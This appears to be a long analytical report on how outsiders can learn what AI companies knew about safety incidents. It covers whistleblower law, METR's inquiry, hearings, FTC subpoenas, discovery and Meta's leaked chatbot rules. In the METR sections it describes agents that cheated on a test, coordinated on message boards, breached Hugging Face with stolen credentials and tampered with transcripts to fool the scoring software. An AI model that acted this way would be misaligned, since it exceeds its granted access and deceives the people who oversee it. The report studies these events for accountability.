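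OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The researchers have not shown that they were dismissed for their safety work. They had campaigned for readable reasoning, and Korbak had argued inside the company that METR needed more access. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers the explanations weak and probably a pretext, because they differed even though the meetings took place at the same time. But a single investigation could find that three people had broken different rules.

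A press report about a model's design prompted the leak inquiry, so OpenAI had a reason to investigate that did not depend on anyone's views. The company had also tolerated open criticism. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be better evidence of its motive. Investigators questioned more people than these three. If someone who used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned on safety kept their job, the stated reason would look like a pretext. Dismissals for similar conduct among people who took no part in the safety debate would support OpenAI's explanation. The written policy and any record of the permission Balesni says he received would also help.

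On 8 October the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to let outside auditors in, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on these discussions, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. That fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but it could publish its rules on talking to outsiders without discussing anyone's case.

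### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have real secrets to protect, including the designs of leading models, which can be worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. This is an allegation, but companies have to protect their meetings before anyone is convicted of spying on them. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model designs with them.

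A leak can also make AI less safe. After The Information's story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. A researcher who reveals a less readable design as a warning could help to spread it, because rivals may copy the design if they learn that it performs better.

Private channels with disappearing messages make leaks harder to trace. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley regard such messages as basic security. Deleting them also deprives the employee who sent them of possible evidence that every secret had been removed.

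These arguments justify strict limits on sharing designs, code and unrepaired flaws, but they are a much weaker reason to hide that a violation happened. A useful report can give the date, the limit the model got past, the systems it reached and the people who knew, without explaining how the model works. A regulator can also receive sensitive details in private, which a newspaper cannot promise to do.

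The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful event cannot count on this exception.

### Does the law cover a contained violation?

Suppose one of OpenAI's responders had disagreed with the 27 June advice to let the suspicious run continue, and had written to a regulator. Assume the responder knew only of activity inside OpenAI's own network and had no reason to think anyone had broken a law.

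California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A responder might qualify, but an engineer on another project who came across the same evidence might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

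The responder would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Scanning inside a research network would probably not have met this requirement in June, since even the responders who had seen the message board thought the run could continue.

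SB 53 also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act itself. Because the act requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, a small escape could qualify if it showed that the company was ignoring its plan. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter, but not to outside researchers or journalists. Korbak, Balesni and Wang might therefore rely on the act for concerns they raised with managers, but probably not for messages to Greenblatt. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

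The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to think their information is true, but the breach may be only suspected or very likely. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. But the report must concern at least a possible breach of the AI Act or its purpose. The act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models offered in Europe, so an unreleased prototype may fall outside them. A responder in San Francisco might also find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

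The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closest to covering the responder. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. Sayidali and colleagues stress that the danger must be "substantial and specific", but does not have to be illegal or catastrophic.

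Even under this bill, a contained violation alone would not be enough. If the company had stopped the run and investigated, the responder would have had no failure to report. The responder would have to argue that carrying on was an inadequate response to a real danger. This argument is plausible for 27 June, although a court might find that the danger was too vague at the time.

| Law | Status | Would it protect the responder? |
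|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not, unless the company had also broken its published safety plan or another part of the act |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Probably not, without a suspected breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Possibly, if the company's response was inadequate |

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unless the whistleblower bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses of that Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

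A House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Employees could lose some protection if the federal rules were narrower than the state laws.

### How often reporting works, and how often reprisals follow

Nobody appears to have published whistleblowing rates for AI companies, so the best figures come from other kinds of misconduct. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, did. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

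Those figures cannot show how often a report succeeds, because they leave out employees whose warnings never became public and people who reported quietly and suffered nothing. A broader survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had faced retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017. Most such reports are internal, and retaliation can mean anything from a colleague's coldness to dismissal. Such a large change in three years suggests that neither figure is a stable estimate.

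Legal protection is often weak in practice. Richard Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% won on appeal. Some of the others may have settled. A new AI law may likewise give employees a right to sue without giving them a good chance of winning.

An employer's motive for dismissing someone is particularly hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Any count of reprisals could be too high or too low, depending on whom the researcher believes in cases like this.

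Reporting inside a company can help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied records from internal hotlines and found that companies with markedly more reports later had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so the hotlines may not account for the whole difference.

Wiblin argues that objections from staff and outside pressure have a remarkable record of changing AI companies' behaviour, but he gives no success rate. The cases of Jones and Kokotajlo partly support his claim. Microsoft blocked prompts and OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, each within about a week of a news report. Both concessions were easy to make. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, but Microsoft kept it on sale.

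## What outside investigators and parliamentary hearings could establish

A company can let outsiders check its account of a safety violation on agreed terms, or a parliament or regulator can use its legal powers to demand answers. OpenAI faced both in 2026, when it invited three researchers to study the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and politicians and regulators in the United States and Australia questioned it about that breach and others.

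| | METR and Redwood Research | Australian parliamentary committee | US Senate subcommittee | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI, by agreement with the researchers | Both houses of parliament | The chairman, Josh Hawley | The FTC, within consumer protection law |
| What they could demand | Nothing, but they could ask for more data | Witnesses and documents, in practice only from within Australia | Nothing by letter; documents and testimony by subpoena | Documents and testimony, with a court's help if necessary |
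| Whom they questioned | Nine OpenAI researchers | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer | METR's president, among others | Not public; reportedly plans to question top executives |
| Who controlled publication | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The committee | The subcommittee | The FTC, which normally keeps its files confidential |

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to work with them. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and four weeks later published their findings in the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it let the researchers use its models for free, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

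The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the researchers read dated from the final week.

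OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Cotra told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days. They did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, METR would probably have published a much less detailed report.

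All the data came from OpenAI, so the researchers tested how complete it was. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR's account of what the agents did that week is therefore strong evidence, although this check could not reveal messages missing from the board's own records.

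### What the agents were doing

About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The attack grew out of the agents' cheating on a test. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. The agents found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

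More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their task. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% managed to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, but METR found only small trials of this. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not people.

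The logs were therefore mostly usable. Anyone at OpenAI who had read them during the attack could have seen what the agents were planning, but METR did not investigate whether anyone had.

### What METR could not ask about staff and leaders

The alert of 27 June, the July outage and the restart of the tests all fell within the dates that OpenAI and METR had agreed on. But METR could not investigate how staff had handled these events, because all seven agreed questions concerned the agents or the test. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The nine OpenAI researchers METR interviewed talked about the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled the data. An investigator studying what staff knew would have asked for the ticket from 27 June and an interview with whoever approved the restart.

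The agreement also left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that those attacks were probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The researchers also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated after the breach.

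OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a broad description of the terms. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

METR also disclosed that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages the concern affected, and a longer visit would not have removed the pressure.

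Investigators who need a company's consent can still examine what its staff knew. Quinn Emanuel questioned Cruise's staff, and WilmerHale questioned OpenAI's former directors. OpenAI could have given METR similar access to the staff who responded to the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal for a full inquiry, which would have taken weeks or months and traced the misbehaviour to particular training runs. That inquiry would have explained much more about the model, but it might not have established who at the company had received a warning.

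### Errors in the AI-assisted analysis

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents in the attack had used. The agents doing the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk told The New York Times that the analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of the model answered that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying because the agent had approval from the message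 board, but that approval had come from the other agents.

METR warns that this bias may have made the agents look more honest, more skilled and better coordinated than they were. Its figures for messages and participants depend less on such judgements than its account of the agents' motives does. The researchers did not notice the analysing model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

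OpenAI's own investigations may also miss violations. Information Age reports that the company is using its models to help search about 50 petabytes of old records for similar incidents. If a model accepts an agent's explanation for a violation, it could classify the violation as normal work, and the company would not know to disclose it.

### How OpenAI defends the arrangement

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and promised to use its lessons in future investigations. METR also called it an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing extra data while the staff were still investigating the breach.

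The best argument for the arrangement is its speed. METR explained the agents' behaviour within six weeks of OpenAI's first statement, before any public inquiry had produced comparable detail. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said trade secrets do not justify such tight terms. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have valuable designs to protect.

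Greg Casar, one of the members of Congress who had written to OpenAI in August, objected that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not the same as public release (Casar, 2026). He is right, but publishing the unedited logs would also give other attackers a record of the agents' methods. A regulator could examine the logs in private and still publish a timeline of who at OpenAI knew what.

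### The Australian hearing of 6 October

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that both houses of Australia's parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least eight days by then, but the Australian government had not heard of it. The committee was set up to examine AI in general, not to investigate OpenAI, and its October hearings also dealt with copyright.

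The committee called Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe*, 2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Such a committee can normally summon witnesses and documents, but it has no practical way to make someone in California attend.

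The Australian parliament can punish false evidence to its committees as contempt. But Australian courts generally cannot use witnesses' testimony to parliament against them. This gives witnesses some freedom to admit mistakes, and Kwon began his testimony with an apology.

He said the notice was late partly because OpenAI had wanted more facts first. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He conceded that neither reason was good enough.

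If staff considered the Medicare breach a technical matter, that would explain why OpenAI chose an inbox for security flaws, but not why the e-mail took four weeks. In July, the company had reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog within a day, so staff could have reported the breach just as quickly.

Press accounts of the hearing do not record Kwon naming anyone who knew about the breach in August. Members heard that "people" had misjudged it, but apparently did not establish who those people were, whether any of them was an executive, or who decided to wait. They could have started by asking Kwon when he first heard of the breach, and from whom. His answer would have shown whether the news had reached an executive before the e-mail went out.

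Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia, Information Age reported. This is plausible, since the agency had noticed nothing in almost three months. But it also makes OpenAI look good, as the source of the warning, and Kwon could not know what the agency might have found later. If he is right, people affected by such a breach may depend entirely on the developer to tell them. Kwon and Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, both said their companies would welcome mandatory reporting.

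The hearing produced some facts that others can check. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach came after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was extending that review back to November 2025. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said OpenAI had warned the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another breach the week before, and that government can confirm when the warning arrived.

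### What emerged after the hearing

The most useful later evidence was the date of 12 August in the government e-mails that Information Age described. A minister released the e-mails almost seven weeks after Kwon appeared. If members had known the date at the hearing, they could have asked who received the security team's record of the breach and what each person did next.

The released messages show how the news travelled through the Australian government, but not what OpenAI's staff said to one another between 12 August and 10 September. To learn that, the committee would need the company's tickets and e-mails, or written answers from named people.

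Witnesses at such hearings can take a question "on notice" and answer it later in writing. By early December, the committee did not appear to have published a report or any such answers from OpenAI. The committee could still recall Kwon. The government has also set up a task force to investigate the breaches and is considering whether they broke Australian law.

### Letters from Congress

American legislators began by writing to OpenAI. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, sent a cooperative letter about the security of test environments. On 10 August, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a sharper letter in which House members asked for the logs of the breach and raised the possibility of negligence.

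OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. According to Casar, it referred the members to its published reports and its Black Hat talk, and did not release the logs. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company provided some of the logs, but Casar's letter is better evidence of what he received.

Casar listed the questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. Several concerned the company's knowledge of earlier problems:

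- how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as one of Reuters' sources claimed
- how many times in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its limits, and whether OpenAI had told anyone.

OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but had not described or counted them. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

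Senator Richard Blumenthal asked some of the most useful questions about OpenAI's leaders in a letter of 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR any information, and when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using outside websites to coordinate. OpenAI had until 24 September to reply, but no reply appears to be public.

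Casar and Blumenthal are Democrats, and their party had no majority in either house, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own. OpenAI could legally ignore their questions, although a knowingly false answer to a congressional investigation can be a crime.

### Josh Hawley's inquiry

Hawley, a Republican, had more influence because he chaired the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had opened an investigation into OpenAI and given the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He asked why it had continued testing after seeing signs of "rogue AI activity", a decision he called "reckless". He also asked for a list of every time in OpenAI's history that agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

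The chairman's document requests went further than METR's agreement. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked for records of the company's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. Those records could include the advice of 27 June and the approval for the restart on 7 July. But his letter was a request, and only a subpoena would have legally obliged OpenAI to comply.

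OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press that the company had already "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)). That report does not explain why responders let the suspicious run continue, so it does not answer Hawley's main question.

The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's deadline. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that companies should publish more about incidents and how well their safeguards work. The article mentions no witness from OpenAI. Painter could describe the agents, but his group had agreed not to examine how OpenAI had responded to them, so the senators had nobody to question about the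 decision that Hawley had called reckless.

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the subcommittee appeared to have published the company's answers, and there was no public sign of a subpoena, though OpenAI may have supplied documents privately. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Hawley will lose the chairmanship and the next chair will decide whether to continue. Blumenthal's party will then have the majority it needs to compel answers to his questions.

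### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The FTC can go to court if a company refuses its demands. On 30 September, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

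Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and information about privacy policies. The agency also reportedly planned to take testimony from both companies' top executives, which would let it compare the executives' public statements with what their staff had told them. These details come from an unnamed source cited by Axios.

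The FTC's legal powers also limit what it is likely to look for. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, and the main model behind the Hugging Face breach had no customers. The agency could tie such a breach to consumer deception if a company had advertised strong safeguards while its records showed repeated failures. It would not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead the public, so it might win a case without establishing which leaders knew about the failures.

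The FTC usually keeps the documents it collects confidential, and outsiders may see them only if it sues or publishes a settlement. By early December it had announced no finding against either company, and nothing public showed what the companies had handed over or refused. Engadget notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with the industry's leadership than with regulation. That is a reason to doubt how hard the agency will press, though it doesn't show that the agency has held back.

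The states are acting separately. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI for information about the breach, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. When California subpoenaed the company, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California's lawsuit may make some of the evidence public before the FTC does.

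### Which of the five steps each method can reach

The table separates what METR and the Australian hearing established from what the Senate or the FTC could obtain with a subpoena.

| Step | METR's investigation | The Australian hearing | A US subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | What the logs contained, but not who read them | OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, in a review of old incidents | Alert logs and lists of who opened them |
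| Understood | How the agents reasoned, but not how staff interpreted their actions | Kwon's statement that staff considered the breach a technical matter | Messages from the time, and testimony from responders |
| Passed on | Outside the agreed questions | No names or dates for August | E-mails and board papers, with their recipients |
| Acted on | Outside the agreed questions | An admission that the response was inadequate | Records of who let the tests continue, and why |
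| Disclosed | Outside the agreed questions | An admission that the notice was late | Drafts, legal advice that is not privileged, and letters to those affected |

METR did best on events recorded in the agents' transcripts, and the Australian members did best on disclosure, because their government had its own record of when OpenAI's warning arrived. Neither inquiry obtained the internal messages that would show how a warning moved from one employee to the next. A company could agree to provide these messages, as Cruise did, but an investigator who relies on its consent cannot require them.

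The public evidence makes it easier to ask for the right records. OpenAI has published the date of the June alert, and the Australian files give a date in August. A committee or regulator can now request the tickets and messages from those days, and the names of everyone who received them. If OpenAI refused a subpoena for them, a judge could decide whether it had to comply.

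## Court records, leaked documents and the legal test of knowledge

In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, has exposed much of what Meta's safety staff wrote about chatbots and children. An earlier leak revealed rules the company used to train the chatbots. Either kind of record can show that a warning existed. A court may also have to decide whether the company "knew" what the warning was about, which is difficult when each employee knew only part of it.

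### How a lawsuit brings records out

Discovery works only if records still exist, so a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant ones, including chats it would normally erase on a schedule. OpenAI says it preserved the storage of its compromised Artifactory service when it took the service offline on 5 July, and that it later moved the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face breach into restricted storage. If it also kept its employees' messages from those weeks, a court could compare what the agents did with what employees wrote about it.

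Each side then sends document requests, such as one for every message about the alert of 27 June. The company's lawyers search for matching records, list any they are withholding on legal grounds and hand over the rest. The list usually gives each document's date, author and recipients, so even a withheld e-mail can help show who received a warning and when.

In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. In US federal courts, they can also require a company to choose someone to speak for it on listed subjects, and that person must first gather what the company knows. The testimony can combine facts that different employees held separately, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone understood at the time.

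The two sides usually exchange documents under a confidentiality order. The public may see them once a party files them or uses them at trial, unless a judge agrees to keep them sealed. Publication can take years. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the state sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before the company released its chatbot companions. Some of the most important messages about the chatbots date from early 2024, but the filing that quoted them did not become public until January 2026.

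### What keeps records out of court

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer's e-mail to a lawyer about an AI system's escape may be privileged, but the engineer must still answer questions about what happened. Copying a lawyer into a routine discussion does not make the discussion privileged, though the other side may need a judge to rule that it isn't.

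A settlement can end a case before the documents become public or the witnesses testify. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta was about to face a federal trial in California over 29 states' claims that it had addicted children and misled users. *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (Business Today, 2026) mentions a $17.1bn multistate settlement that month over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. States that settle get money sooner and avoid the risk of losing, but the public may lose the chance to hear executives cross-examined.

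Sealing can have the same effect while a case continues. An AI developer could reasonably ask a judge to seal logs that reveal a model's design or an unfixed flaw, but it would have a weaker argument for sealing the record of when an executive received an alert.

Some messages no longer exist when lawyers ask for them. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had let employees decide which chats to save for an antitrust case, although the system deleted many chats after 24 hours by default. He concluded that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents, and he told the jury in *Epic v. Google* that it could assume the lost chats would have hurt the company. Federal judges generally cannot give jurors that instruction about lost electronic records without a finding of intent.

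### Investigators who work for the lawyers

In its account of its response to the July breach, OpenAI mentions "third-party experts retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike". Lawyers often need a technical expert to explain what happened, and privilege can cover the expert's communications with them. A separate rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. OpenAI might therefore be able to withhold CrowdStrike's drafts, interview notes and advice in a lawsuit, but it could not use the arrangement to withhold the original alerts and tickets.

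When deciding whether a company can withhold an investigation report, courts look at why the company needed it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach by the security firm Mandiant. The bank's lawyers had arranged the investigation, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. In 2015, by contrast, a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed material from an investigation of its own breach. That investigation was for Target's lawyers, and the company had run a separate one for ordinary business purposes.

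OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. An opponent could argue that a company would need that help after any serious breach, whether or not it expected a lawsuit. The opponent might also argue that OpenAI gave up some protection by publishing results CrowdStrike had checked. OpenAI could answer that it published its own findings, not its advisers' work for the lawyers. The contract, the instructions to CrowdStrike and the list of people who received its work would help a judge decide.

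A company can learn less from an incident when it hires experts through lawyers, though the practice is common and is not a sign of concealment. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks and reported in 2023 that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports, for fear that a court would release them. The engineers who have to repair the system may then receive less information.

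### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot when building and training the company's AI products. The Reuters story, carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), says the rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

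A chatbot that flirted with a child did not break those rules, because Meta had made them too permissive. The case produced both a leak and court records about what the company's staff knew.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on these conversations inconsistently. Meta refused to give Reuters the revised rules.

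In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, US Senator Markey called the error "inexplicable". The people who approved the document may have missed the passage because they skimmed the document or read only the parts about their own work. If they discussed the passage and let it stand, "error" would be a poor description. The document's earlier versions and the reviewers' comments would help to show which happened.

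### What Meta's executives heard

The New Mexico filing contains messages from Meta's safety staff. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to romantic characters under 18 that adults could talk to. He did not think creating and marketing them was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an e-mail that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use for the companions.

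Clegg's e-mail is strong evidence that a top executive understood the danger, although the story does not give its date or recipients. The evidence about the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is less direct. None of the documents cited in the filing includes a message or memo that he wrote. They contain other people's accounts of his views:

- In a February 2024 message, an unnamed employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with characters under 18.
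- According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a freer approach to adults' conversations about sex.
- In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the AI off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

The state argued that Zuckerberg had driven the company to reject its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots and on underage romantic characters. Each side has some support, since Zuckerberg appears to have agreed with Sinha about adults and underage characters but refused the parental controls. Stone's published reply does not address that refusal.

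The March messages also describe staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18. Romantic chatbots for teenagers therefore seem to have been a product under development, which makes it harder to dismiss the leaked rules as an isolated mistake. But the quoted messages don't mention the leaked document or show that anyone had approved its passage about children. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, the week before the filing became public, while it built a new version.

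### The verdict, the judgment and the appeals

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the effects on children's mental health. Meta said it worked hard to keep people safe and was open about the difficulty of finding harmful content.

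The jury counted 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375m. The court had told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The penalty therefore reflects how many young people were affected rather than how many lies Meta told, and it doesn't identify the employees who knew.

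In one exhibit, an internal document from June 2019, Meta staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "Groomers" were teenagers. In another, from October 2020, an employee wrote that 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules came from a feature that suggested new contacts. These records show what some employees knew about Meta's recommendation systems years before the lawsuit, but not what any executive knew about chatbots.

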